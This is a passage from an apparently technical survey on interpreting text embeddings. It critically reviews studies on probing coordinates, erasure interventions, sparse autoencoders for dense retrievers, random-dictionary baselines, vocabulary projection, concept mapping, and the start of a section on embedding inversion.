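| Negation | 99.3% | 11 | 58.0% |
| Active or passive voice | 100% | 30 | 52.0% |
| Synonyms | 74.0% | 392 | 46.3% |

The study passes the simplest checks. It tests on new sentences, uses a simple classifier, and gets 52% on the unrelated pairs, where there is nothing to find. But its 74% accuracy on synonyms is suspicious. The order of two synonyms has no meaning, as Karwa and Singh acknowledge, so accuracy there should also be about 50%. This suggests that Gemini tended to put one kind of word first, perhaps the plainer one. Similar habits may have helped the classifier on other properties, and testing on new sentences can't reveal them if Gemini wrote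 those too.

The 100 lowest-ranked coordinates are also too weak a baseline, because the ranking selected them for being uninformative. Random coordinates would be fairer. The study comes close to this test when it uses the top 25 coordinates for one property to classify another. The top 25 for the unrelated pairs, which should be nearly a random choice, classified tense with 91.5% accuracy. So although the ranking does find good coordinates, almost any two dozen contain much of the information about tense. This fits Takeshita and colleagues' finding that embedders lose little when half their coordinates are deleted at random.

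The names given to coordinates also need testing. Karwa and Singh's strongest coordinate for negation is number 544, but every negated sentence in their data contains "not", whose token vector is averaged into the sentence embedding. Testing sentences such as "The project lacks funding" would show whether coordinate 544 responds to negation or only to the word "not". The study also doesn't show that BERT uses these coordinates. Karwa and Singh leave testing this by blanking them out to future work.

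### One neuron, three patterns

People often name a direction by reading the texts that score highest on it. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed how badly this can go wrong. They took 624,712 sentences from four datasets: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering set, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. They embedded each sentence as BERT's final vector for the marker at the front of the text. For each of the embedding's 768 coordinates, or neurons, they listed the ten sentences with the highest values in each dataset.

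On Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. In the Wikipedia passages, they began with a date and described an event. In the novels, they described someone pulling an object out of a pocket or a briefcase. Anyone who looked at only one dataset would have found a convincing name for the neuron, but the name would have depended on the dataset.

To see how common this was, pairs of annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. They knew which dataset each set came from, but not whether its sentences were top-scoring or chosen at random.

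| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Where annotators found a pattern, it covered an average of 6.8 of the ten top sentences for neurons and 6.9 for random directions. Neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets. A random direction produces a clear theme among its top sentences just as often as a neuron does, so such a theme is no evidence that a neuron is special. Researchers who work with sparse autoencoders also need to compare their results with random directions.

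Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to how sentences are arranged in the space. The datasets occupy different regions, so a linear classifier can tell most of them apart, and neighbouring sentences within a region tend to be alike. Suppose the song questions lie near (3, 8) and the sentences with dates lie near (3, −8). The two groups are about 16 apart, but both project to about 3 on the first axis. If 3 is the highest projection in each dataset, the first axis will seem to represent songs in one and dates in the other.

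To test the role of neighbours, they compared how similar a direction's top sentences are to each other with how similar those sentences are to their nearest neighbours in the full space. The two distributions overlapped more for directions with a pattern than for those without (0.026 versus 0.010, where 1 is complete overlap). The difference is statistically significant, but both scores are so low that neighbourhoods may be only part of the explanation. Unusual sentences also play a role. The 1% of Quora sentences furthest from the rest filled 48% of the places in the top-ten lists, though the illusion persisted without them.

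The third reason is that people see patterns that aren't there. One annotator reported 0.56 patterns per direction and another 1.6.

Some directions keep their meaning across datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted the sentences into five equal groups by a neuron's value and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. Within a single dataset, 23 to 30% of all neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, against 1.7% by chance. Only 1.9% showed it in all four datasets, but that is still far more than chance would produce. A steady trend along the whole axis, repeated in several collections, is much better evidence of a direction's meaning than ten sentences from one end.

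Later studies have tried to avoid the illusion by using more varied text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) drew its examples from the Pile, a collection of many datasets, and counted how many of those datasets contributed to each neuron's top examples. It acknowledges that a neuron's strongest examples might still all come from one kind of text.

### Does the model use the direction?

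A direction can pass all these tests without affecting what the model does. For instance, sentence length may be easy to read from an embedding simply because it correlates with many other things.

Erasure tests whether the model relies on a property. If *u* is a direction of length 1, replacing each vector *x* with *x* − (*x*·*u*)*u* makes every projection onto *u* zero. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this to BERT's final token vectors. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions it used, and repeated this on what was left until no new probe could beat guessing the most common label by more than one percentage point. Then they measured how well BERT could still predict the word at each position. Its accuracy before erasure was 94%.

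| Erased property | Probe accuracy before erasure | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
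| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could predict where phrases start and end, but erasing this information did not hurt performance. Erasing the 12 part-of-speech classes, however, lowered performance by 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by only about 4. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the performance drop, although six cases are too few to conclude much.

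The result for phrases comes from BERT's last layer, and BERT may use phrase boundaries only in earlier layers. BERT could also see the words in this test. When Elazar and colleagues hid them, erasing information about phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%, so phrase boundaries seem to help slightly when BERT predicts hidden words.

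A drop in accuracy is also hard to interpret if the erasure removes too much. Removing 738 of 768 directions leaves only 30, and removing that many at random was enough to ruin BERT's predictions. Elazar and colleagues checked for this by giving the erased labels back to the model and retraining its output layer. Accuracy recovered to 97% for the 12 parts of speech but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so erasing grammatical relations had destroyed other information too.

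*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) recommends two more targeted methods. Mean projection removes the directions that separate the average vectors of the classes, and LEACE makes the smallest change that prevents linear classifiers from detecting the property. Like the original method, both remove only information that a linear probe can detect, so a later layer could still recover the property nonlinearly.

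### Vectors that no text produces

Interventions can also mislead. Erasing a direction, or pushing a vector along it, may produce a vector that no real text would produce, and the model's output for that vector may have nothing to do with how the model normally works. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, tested three common kinds of intervention, including adding the difference between two class averages. All three produced vectors that differed from natural vectors more than natural vectors differed from each other.

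Their small worked example shows how this can mislead. Each input (*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*) feeds three units, and any negative result becomes zero:

- unit 1: 0.75*a* + 0.25*b* + 0.5*d* − 0.5
- unit 2: *b* − 0.5
- unit 3: *a* + *b* − *c* − *d*

The network answers "A" if the three results add up to more than zero. The real A inputs are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), which activate units 1 and 2. The real B inputs are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which activate no units. The average A input minus the average B input is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this to the first B input gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which activates only unit 3 and changes the answer to "A". No real input activates unit 3, so the changed answer doesn't show that the network uses this direction on real inputs.

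Grant and colleagues suggest moving such a vector back to the nearest point between real A inputs, here (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). The total is then zero and the answer is no longer "A". They take this to confirm that the original effect came from the unnatural vector. However, an average of real vectors can also be a vector that no text produces. This point is exactly halfway between the two real A inputs, and the network doesn't recognise it as A either.

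Moving a vector outside its natural range can be harmless, because the next layer may not use the part that has become unnatural. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far an intervention moves the vectors and repeating it in different contexts, because a change that seems harmless in one context can alter the output in another.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports such a check for Google's Gemma 3. The altered vectors had cosine similarities above 0.99 with the originals, and their lengths changed by at most 10%. The study concludes that the vectors stayed within the natural range. Their lengths did, but a cosine above 0.99 doesn't show that their directions did, because 95% of the natural pairs at the same positions had cosines of at least 0.997. When a few dominant coordinates make all vectors look alike, a high cosine is only weak evidence that an altered vector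 is still natural. Kozlowski and colleagues controlled only the length when they moved "winter" along their scales.

Straight lines are a particular problem when the natural vectors lie on a curve. If the months form a circle, the point halfway between January and July is near the centre, where there is no month. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) therefore fits a curved surface to a model's natural vectors and moves along it, so a path from January to July would pass through the months in between.

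## Breaking passage embeddings into features with sparse autoencoders

Independent component analysis can find only as many axes as an embedding has coordinates, often 768, but passages differ in far more ways than that. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network, avoids this limit by learning a dictionary of thousands of directions and rewriting each embedding as a sum of just a few of them. Each dictionary entry, called a feature, has a fixed direction and a strength that varies from text to text.

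### Superposition

SAEs are based on the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic set out in 2022. It holds that a network can represent more properties than it has dimensions, as long as only a few of them are present at a time. An embedding *x* with *n* entries is then a sum of *m* feature directions,

*x* = *a*₁*f*₁ + *a*₂*f*₂ + … + *a*ₘ*f*ₘ,

where *m* is much larger than *n*. The strengths *a*₁ … *a*ₘ are never negative, and nearly all of them are zero for any one text.

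Two dimensions can hold three topics if we spread their directions evenly: medicine = (1, 0), law = (−0.5, 0.87) and sport = (−0.5, −0.87). A text about medicine alone has the embedding (1, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so ignoring the negative values gives the right answer. A text about medicine and law has the embedding (0.5, 0.87), with dot products of 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both topics appear at half their true strength. A text about all three has the embedding (0, 0), the same as a text about none of them. The scheme fails when too many features are active at once. Real embeddings have room for more features, because two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.04.

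### From an embedding to named features

An SAE has to learn both the directions and the strengths from the embeddings alone. It processes each embedding in three steps:

1. The encoder computes a score for every feature, *u* = *W*ₑ*x* + *b*ₑ. Each score is the dot product of the embedding with one row of the matrix *W*ₑ, plus an offset.
2. Top-*k* selection keeps the *k* highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The result is the sparse code *z*.
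3. The decoder multiplies each remaining feature's direction *d*ⱼ by its strength and adds them up, giving the reconstruction *x̂* = *b* + Σⱼ *z*ⱼ*d*ⱼ.

Training adjusts the encoder, the directions and the offsets to reduce the reconstruction loss ‖*x* − *x̂*‖², averaged over many texts. Suppose the encoder and decoder both use the toy directions, the offsets are zero and *k* = 1. The embedding (0.9, 0.2) gets scores of 0.9 for medicine, −0.28 for law and −0.62 for sport. Only the medicine score is kept, so the reconstruction is (0.9, 0) and the loss is 0.2² = 0.04.

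The loss uses no labels and doesn't measure whether the features are meaningful. Researchers hope that the best way to rebuild the embeddings of millions of texts from a few features each is to learn properties the texts share. Early SAEs didn't fix *k*. They kept every positive score and added a penalty on the sum of the scores to the loss. A newer variant, BatchTopK, keeps the *nk* highest scores across a batch of *n* texts, so a complicated passage can use more features than a simple one.

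Training produces features that have numbers but no names. To name a feature, researchers collect the texts that activate it most strongly and ask a language model what those texts have in common.

### Fidelity against readability

Park, Kim and Ko (2025), in *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, applied this method to SimLM, a dense retriever (a search model that ranks passages by how similar their embeddings are to the query's). They embedded 8.8 million web passages and half a million queries from MS MARCO, a Microsoft search dataset, and trained SAEs with 24,576 features on the resulting 768-coordinate embeddings. GPT-4.1 mini then named each feature in one to eight words after reading the 30 passages that activated it most strongly.

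To measure fidelity, they replaced SimLM's embeddings with the reconstructions and searched again. They scored each query as 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, or 0 if the top ten contained none, and averaged the scores over all queries (MRR@10). To measure readability, they used an intrusion test like the one for topic models. They gave GPT-4.1 mini the nine passages that activated a feature most strongly, plus a random passage on which the feature was inactive, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 10% of the time.

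| Active features per text | Variance lost | MRR@10 | Intruders found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 19.0% | 0.328 | 85.9% |
| 48 | 16.4% | 0.338 | 82.9% |
| 64 | 14.6% | 0.347 | 80.8% |
| 128 | 10.7% | 0.371 | 76.4% |
| Original 768 coordinates | none | 0.411 | 46% |

Going from 32 to 128 active features recovers about half of the lost search quality, but the features become harder to read. One likely reason is that an SAE with more active features can use some of them for small corrections that have no theme. Park and colleagues chose the 32-feature version for their explanations, so they are explaining a retriever that scores a fifth lower than SimLM. The loss is mostly near the top of the ranking. With 32 features, the top 1,000 results still contained 96% of the relevant passages, compared with 99% for the original. The features are therefore better at explaining why a passage is in the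 top 1,000 than at explaining its exact rank near the top.

Six graduate students in machine learning also tested the descriptions. In each trial, a student saw the named features of one passage, with their strengths, and had to pick that passage out of ten. They were right in 94.3% of 600 trials. This shows that the features capture the subject of a passage, but the nine wrong answers were random passages, presumably mostly about other subjects, so the test was much easier than telling apart ten passages about kidney disease would be.

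In a second task, the students predicted which of two passages SimLM had ranked higher for a query. They were right 90 to 94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. However, they could read the passages as well as the features, and Park and colleagues had no comparison group that saw only the passages, so much of this accuracy may have come from reading the passages alone.

The students also saw adjusted strengths, which Park and colleagues calculated by multiplying each feature's strength by its inverse document frequency (IDF), the logarithm of the ratio of all passages to those in which the feature is active. In a passage about prices in the 1960s, the strongest feature before the adjustment was "Definitions and concept distinctions in text", at 4.94, while a feature about financial benchmarks of 1960 had only 0.90. The first fell to zero, which means that it is active in nearly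 every passage, and the second rose to 5.80. The adjusted list is far easier to read, but SimLM does not apply IDF weights. Hiding a common feature is therefore misleading if its strength varies between passages, though harmless if it adds about the same amount to every passage's score.

### What shared features leave out

The same features can explain a match between a query and a passage. If the query's code has strengths *a*ᵢ and the passage's has strengths *b*ⱼ, and we ignore the offset and scale every direction to length 1, the dot product of the two reconstructions is

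Σᵢ *a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ *a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ(*d*ᵢ·*d*ⱼ).

The first sum covers the features that the query and passage share. The second covers pairs of different features whose directions overlap. If the query and passage each have 32 active features, there are 1,024 pairs, and at least 992 of them belong to the second sum. Each pair probably contributes little, but together they could matter, and a list of shared features leaves them out.

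In one of Park and colleagues' examples, for the query "which pathogen depends on living cells", SimLM ranked a passage about immune defences near the top and missed the one that explained how viruses need a host. The query and both passages activated a feature for pathogens. The query and the wrong passage also shared a feature for the immune system. The right passage activated a feature for viruses as "pseudo-living entities requiring host cells", which was not active in the query. These features offer a plausible explanation of the error, but confirming it would require changing them and checking whether the ranking changed.

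### Interventions on the similarity score

Cai, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Xetrieval*, carried out interventions of this kind. They also tried to fix a weakness of ordinary SAEs, whose features in many cases describe only the form of a text. For a question about Karl Marx's account of profit and a passage about surplus value, the ordinary SAE's shared features were "Economic theory explanations with conceptual frameworks" and "Detailed explanations of concepts", which do little to explain why the passage is relevant.

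In their remedy, a language model first writes a summary of each training document, a statement of its purpose and a set of questions and answers about it. Three small networks, called feature elicitors, then learn to predict the embeddings of these texts from the document's own embedding, so the texts don't have to be generated for new documents. The SAE trains on queries, documents and the generated texts. To explain a match, the method lists the features that are active in the query and also in the document's embedding or at least one of its three predicted variants. For the Marx example, this gave "Capitalist employment and wage labor", "Surplus value and capitalist profit" and "Prices, wages, and income distribution".

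These names are more useful, but the last two features were active only in the predicted variants, which the retriever does not use when it computes its score. Cai and colleagues therefore tested the features on the original document embedding from the retriever e5-large. They either erased the selected directions from this embedding or kept only the part along them, then scaled the result to length 1 and computed its cosine similarity with the query. Erasing the selected features lowered the similarity on all seven datasets, and retaining only those features raised it. Both effects were larger than with the same number of features from the ordinary SAE. Erasing features that were active in the document but not shared with the query raised the similarity, and retaining only those features lowered it.

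Much of this pattern follows from geometry. Suppose the query is (1, 0) and the document is (0.6, 0.8), so their cosine is 0.6. Erasing the document's first coordinate leaves (0, 0.8), and the cosine drops to 0. Keeping only the first coordinate, which here is the same as erasing the second, leaves (0.6, 0), and the cosine rises to 1. Any direction close to the query's would pass this test, whether or not it had a meaning. Since features are active in a query largely because they resemble it, even a meaningless dictionary might produce changes in cosine with the same signs. The comparison with the ordinary SAE is more informative, though it slightly favours Xetrieval, which picks its strongest shared features from a larger pool while the ordinary SAE uses all of its shared features.

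Cai and colleagues included an untrained SAE in another test, in which a language model, Qwen3-32B, read a feature's description and judged which texts in a mixed set would activate the feature. It was generally more accurate with Xetrieval's descriptions than with those from the ordinary or untrained SAE. They didn't run the erasure and retention tests with the untrained SAE, which would have shown how much of the effect comes from geometry.

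Another experiment gives better evidence that the features are useful. It used 30% of each dataset's queries to find features that relevant pairs share more often than irrelevant ones, then changed the strength of these features and searched with the remaining 70%. Suppressing the features mostly made the results worse. Amplifying them maintained or improved the results, while amplifying other features made the results worse. The exception was Signal-1M, a collection of tweets, perhaps because short tweets on many topics have few useful features in common.

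### Do the names hold in other collections?

Names based on the texts that activate a neuron most strongly can change from one dataset to the next, as the experiments with BERT showed. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, tested for this in medical search. They trained SAEs on CURE, a collection of 244,600 passages and 2,000 clinical questions, named the features from that collection, and applied the same names to five others. The SAE in their main example has 3,072 features, with 64 active per text, and takes embeddings from BGE, a general-purpose model.

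The language model MedGemma read a feature's description and a new text, then estimated the probability that the feature was active. The table gives the average correlation between its estimates and the truth, along with the results for BGE's own coordinates and for an autoencoder trained on the same data without requiring sparse codes.

| Collection | SAE features | Trained, not sparse | BGE's coordinates |
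|---|---|---|---|
| CURE | 0.440 | 0.317 | 0.210 |
| MIRIAD (medical papers) | 0.334 | 0.205 | 0.202 |
| Bioinformatics | 0.290 | 0.194 | 0.110 |
| Medical sciences | 0.286 | 0.200 | 0.086 |
| NFCorpus (nutrition) | 0.257 | 0.191 | 0.149 |
| Biology | 0.226 | 0.138 | 0.052 |

The names keep half to three-quarters of their predictive value when carried over. Simple lists of distinctive words reached a correlation of 0.439 on CURE, nearly as good as a language model's descriptions. Showing MedGemma the texts that activated a feature most strongly worked worse, with a correlation of 0.308.

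Five medical experts did much better than MedGemma. Their averaged judgments were right for 27 of 30 description-passage pairs. However, Bouchacourt and Brison drew the 30 features from the 60 with the best automatic scores, out of more than 2,000, so the result shows how good the best descriptions are.

This SAE also changes how the search engine ranks passages. Its training adds a contrastive loss on the sparse codes, and the engine then ranks passages by the cosine between these codes. On CURE, the source of its training material, this raised the search score from BGE's 53.1 to 57.1 out of 100. On all five other collections, the 64-feature codes scored lower than BGE's own embeddings, for example 68.8 against 77.2 on MIRIAD. The features therefore explain a new retriever rather than BGE itself.

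In return, the explanations are exact. The cosine between two sparse codes involves only the features they share, so there is no second sum to leave out. Each feature contributes the product of its strengths in the two codes, after both are scaled to length 1. One query was about what laboratory monitoring newborns on oral retinoids need. A passage about acne patients ranked fourth, while the passage with the answer ranked 23rd. The table shows the contributions of the four features that most separate the two passages.

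| Feature | Acne passage (rank 4) | Correct passage (rank 23) |
|---|---|---|
| Retinoids | 0.150 | 0.099 |
| Laboratory | 0.056 | 0 |
| Surveillance | 0.050 | 0 |
| Infant health | 0 | 0.044 |

The acne passage ranked above the correct one because it repeats the words of the question, although it never mentions children. The correct passage recommends blood tests every three months without using the words "laboratory" or "monitoring". An operator could, for example, give more weight to the patient group.

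### Features as search terms

Sparse codes resemble lists of words, in that most entries are zero and each text has a few that matter. This makes it possible to search them with BM25, a formula from the 1990s that search engines still use for word matching. It adds up one term for each query word that occurs in the document,

IDF × *f*(*k*₁ + 1) / (*f* + *k*₁(1 − *b* + *bL*)),

where *f* is the number of times the word occurs and *L* is the document's length divided by the average length. The IDF factor gives rare words more weight. The constant *k*₁ limits the effect of repetition: with *k*₁ = 1.2 and a document of average length, one occurrence gives a factor of 1 and ten give only 1.96. The constant *b* sets the penalty for long documents.

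Park and colleagues replaced the word counts with the strengths of their features. With up to 24 features per passage, this gave an MRR@10 of 0.343, compared with 0.183 for BM25 on words and 0.411 for SimLM. The index took up 0.57 gigabytes, while SimLM's embeddings took up 26.

Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Terms*, use a vector for each token instead of one per passage. They train an SAE on token vectors from a retriever's last layer, using ordinary web text and no search data. The SAE has 32,768 features, of which 16 can be active per token. To index a document, they add up each feature's strengths over all tokens and take the square root. BM25 then treats the features as words. BM25 suits vocabularies with very uneven word frequencies. In natural language, for example, the tenth most common word is about a tenth as frequent as the most common one, and the SAE features roughly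 follow this pattern.

The table compares the method with the retrievers' normal scoring. BEIR is a standard set of 15 search tasks, scored from 0 to 1. LIMIT, a benchmark by Weller and colleagues, is easy for word matching but designed to be very hard for search that uses one vector per text. The LIMIT score is the share of relevant documents that appear in the top 20 results.

| Method | BEIR average | LIMIT, top 20 |
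|---|---|---|
| BM25 on words | 0.419 | 94.9% |
| Contriever, one vector per text | 0.415 | 2.7% |
| Contriever with Latent Terms | 0.474 | 51.0% |
| Nomic, one vector per text | 0.521 | not reported |
| Nomic with Latent Terms | 0.526 | not reported |
| GTE-ModernColBERT, one vector per token | 0.547 | 85.7% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT with Latent Terms | 0.500 | 83.2% |
| BERT without search training, with Latent Terms | 0.245 | not reported |

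On LIMIT, Contriever found about 19 times as many of the relevant documents with Latent Terms as without. Clavié and colleagues conclude that dense retrievers contain more information than their usual scoring method can use. The evidence is convincing for the token vectors, but it doesn't show that the information is still in the text embedding, because Latent Terms uses the token vectors before the model combines them. GTE-ModernColBERT, which compares token vectors directly, does well on LIMIT without an SAE, so much of the loss probably happens when a retriever compresses a whole document into one vector. The poor result for plain BERT suggests that the useful structure comes from search training.

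Clavié and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro sort all the features from a retriever's token vectors into three types. They checked 500 of its labels and agreed with all of them. About a third of the features respond to a particular word, such as "bridge", in any context. A tenth cover a narrow idea, such as buying and purchasing, and the rest cover a broad topic, such as archaeology. This mix may help explain why the method works, since both exact words and broader topics are useful in search.

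### Would a random dictionary do as well?

This evidence would be weaker if a dictionary of random directions could produce it too. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this in two ways. First, they built artificial 100-dimensional vectors from 3,200 known feature directions, with about 20 active at a time. They then trained four kinds of SAE on these vectors with the correct settings. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, all four kinds explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them, including BatchTopK, recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions, nearly all common ones, while simple top-*k* selection recovered 43%. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the right features.

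The second test used SAEs trained on token vectors from inside two language models, with one part of each SAE kept close to its random starting values. The table shows the results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

| Version | Variance explained | Probe on one feature | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Directions kept near random ones | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
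| Directions fixed at random | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The probe predicts a property, such as the sentiment of a review, from a single feature, where guessing would score 0.5. The editing test replaces some of the feature strengths for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan while still associating it with French. Korznikov and colleagues also had a language model name the features and use the names to predict which texts activate them. Its accuracy was 0.90 for the trained SAE and 0.88 for the SAE whose directions were kept close to random ones. They conclude that the usual measures aren't enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

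Training could still shape the near-random version's directions considerably. Each direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with a random vector *r* of length 1. That allows a direction of 0.8*r* + 0.6*v*, where *v* is learned and can be any vector of length 1 perpendicular to *r*. Such a direction has a cosine of 0.6 with *v*, whereas a typical cosine between random vectors in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions is 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given true feature has practically no chance of lying within the permitted range of any direction, which rules out a close match but still allows a strong partial one. Training could also change this version's encoder, which determines which texts activate a feature.

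The fully random parts did worse. With a random encoder, only about 30% of the features had a naming score above 0.7. Across both models, the trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They also did significantly better in 21 of 30 probe comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. So training improves the features, though by less than many people assumed. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on the method.

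Korznikov and colleagues found that the trained SAEs were only 3 to 8% ahead of the best partly random ones even when probes used five features at once. This weakens the defence that groups of features might represent a concept together even if single ones don't. That defence would not help much with explanations either, because these name one feature at a time.

### No single correct dictionary

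Even a well-trained SAE offers only one of many possible decompositions, as Leask, Bussmann and colleagues argue in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). They found that larger SAEs contain features that smaller ones miss, and that many features can be split further. A feature for Einstein splits into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Paulo and Belrose (2025) report that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features. Clavié and colleagues trained each of their SAEs five times and averaged the search scores. But feature numbers, like the coordinate numbers of an embedding, are specific to one training run, so 4384 identifies their "bridge" feature only in the run that produced it.

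A decomposition can be useful without being unique. A library can file the same book under "medicine" or "kidney diseases", and either heading may help a reader find it. The lack of a unique decomposition matters more to someone who needs a complete list of features. For example, an auditor who finds no feature for a person's ethnicity might wrongly conclude that the retriever doesn't represent it. The dictionary may have been too small, or may have split ethnicity among several features.

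A feature can also have several meanings, and its name may not show them all. The name of one feature in Park and colleagues' dictionary, "Seasonal identity and feminine name trends", shows two, perhaps combined because Autumn and Summer are also first names. But a feature could respond to one theme in its 30 strongest passages and to something else at lower strengths, and a name based on those passages would leave out the second meaning.

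Bouchacourt and Brison's results suggest that a feature's name fits its weaker activations less well. On CURE, MedGemma gave an average probability of 0.46 when a feature was among the five strongest in a text, 0.13 when it ranked between 46th and 64th, and 0.06 when it was inactive. The weak activations may reflect a second meaning, a faint trace of the named one, or mostly noise. Reading texts sampled from every level of activation, not just the strongest, would help distinguish these possibilities.

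### What the criticisms mean for text embeddings

Korznikov and colleagues tested token vectors inside language models, so their figures don't automatically apply to embeddings of whole passages. Their argument applies most directly to Park and colleagues, who used BatchTopK and relied on reconstruction and intrusion tests without a random dictionary. The comparison with SimLM's own coordinates partly makes up for that omission. In BERT, the top texts of single coordinates looked no more coherent than those of random directions, so SimLM's coordinates are a reasonable stand-in for a random encoder, and the trained features beat them by 86% to 46%. This supports the claim that each feature picks out similar passages, but it is much weaker evidence that SimLM builds its embeddings from the dictionary's directions.

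The medical study compares its features with coordinates and a dense model, but it too lacks a comparison with a random dictionary. However, its test is harder than the naming test of Korznikov and colleagues, because the names had to work on collections that were not used to choose them.

Latent Terms depends least on whether the features are real, since its main evidence is search quality. It discards the SAE's decoder after training, so only a random encoder is a relevant baseline. Similar tokens would tend to activate the same features even in a random encoder, so it might also provide a usable vocabulary. Clavié and colleagues don't report testing one, so it isn't clear how much of the result depends on training the SAE.

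The lack of a single correct dictionary affects all four studies to different degrees. If Park and colleagues retrained their SAE, they might get a different explanation for the same SimLM ranking, with no obvious way to choose between the two. Bouchacourt and Brison's system ranks passages by their features, so retraining would change both the ranking and its explanation. The features' contributions add up to the score the system used, even where a feature's name is wrong.

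## Decoding vectors into text and building embeddings with named dimensions

Researchers can decode a vector into text or design an embedding whose dimensions have names from the start, instead of naming directions afterwards. Both approaches produce readable descriptions, but these can still be inaccurate.

### Projecting a vector onto the vocabulary

BERT learned by predicting hidden words. To make a prediction, its output layer compares the processed vector at the hidden position with an output vector for each of the roughly 30,000 tokens in its vocabulary. Each token's score *s*ₜ is the dot product of the two vectors plus an offset, and its probability is exp(*s*ₜ)/Σ exp(*s*). Vocabulary projection feeds a different vector, such as a text embedding, through the same layer and lists the most probable tokens.

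Suppose the embedding is (2, 1), the offsets are zero, and the output vectors are doctor = (1, 1), nurse = (1, 0.5) and guitar = (−1, 1). The scores are 3, 2.5 and −1, which give probabilities of 62%, 37% and 1% and suggest that the text is about medicine.

In 2023, Ram and colleagues applied this method to dense retrievers and found that the token lists captured much of the texts' meaning. They also linked the retrievers' trouble with rare names to the lists often omitting parts of those names. The method's success is somewhat surprising, because BERT's output layer learned to decode vectors for single positions, before search training changed the network. The method also requires that layer, which providers of commercial embedders don't release, and it outputs only single tokens.

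### Mapping a vector to named concepts

*Interpreting Embedding Spaces by Conceptualization* (Simhi and Markovitch, 2022) presents a method that needs only the embedder's outputs. It embeds the names of Wikipedia categories, such as "Machine learning" or "Disease outbreaks", and describes a text by its cosine similarity to each name. The categories form a hierarchy, with 37 at the top level and 3,467 two levels down. To keep the list manageable, the method starts from the top level and repeatedly adds subcategories of whichever category best fits the texts under study.

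The concepts can show how embedders differ. For "FC Barcelona", an early Sentence-BERT model gave "Government of Spain", "Spanish people" and "Catalan culture", while a newer model based on RoBERTa gave "Teams", "Sport by city" and "Saints". Direct comparisons showed the same difference. The early model placed the club closer to "politics in Spain" than to "Miami Dolphins" (0.57 against 0.42), while the newer one placed it closer to "Miami Dolphins" (0.40 against 0.30).

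Classifiers trained on the concept scores mostly made the same decisions as classifiers trained on the original embeddings. But Simhi and Markovitch point out that this is little evidence that the concept names are meaningful. If we labelled each of the 768 coordinates with a random English word, the labels would be readable but meaningless, and a classifier would still make exactly the same decisions.

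They therefore tested whether the concepts convey what the embedding contains. Three graduate students saw only a document's top three concepts and chose between two classes. Their majority vote matched a classifier trained on the embeddings for 57 of 77 documents. The sample included many of the classifier's mistakes, so always choosing the true class would have matched it for only 40 documents. The concepts must therefore reveal some of the ways the embedding is misleading. However, the sample is small, and the tests covered only topics, since Wikipedia's categories don't describe properties like sentiment well.

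### Recovering the text itself

*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) defines embedding inversion as trying to generate a text approximately equal to the original from the embedding alone. The paper is a reproducibility study of Vec2Text, the best-known inversion method. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues developed Vec2Text in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023) to test whether someone who steals a database of embeddings can read the documents.

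The search is for the text *x* that maximises cos(φ(*x*), *e*), where φ is the embedder and *e* is the stolen vector. Trying every possible text would take forever, so Vec2Text makes a guess and improves it:

1. A language model trained on pairs of texts and embeddings writes a first guess from *e*.
2. The embedder computes the guess's own embedding, *ê*.
3. A second model reads *e*, *ê*, the difference *e* − *ê* and the words of the guess, and writes a better guess. Steps 2 and 3 then repeat.

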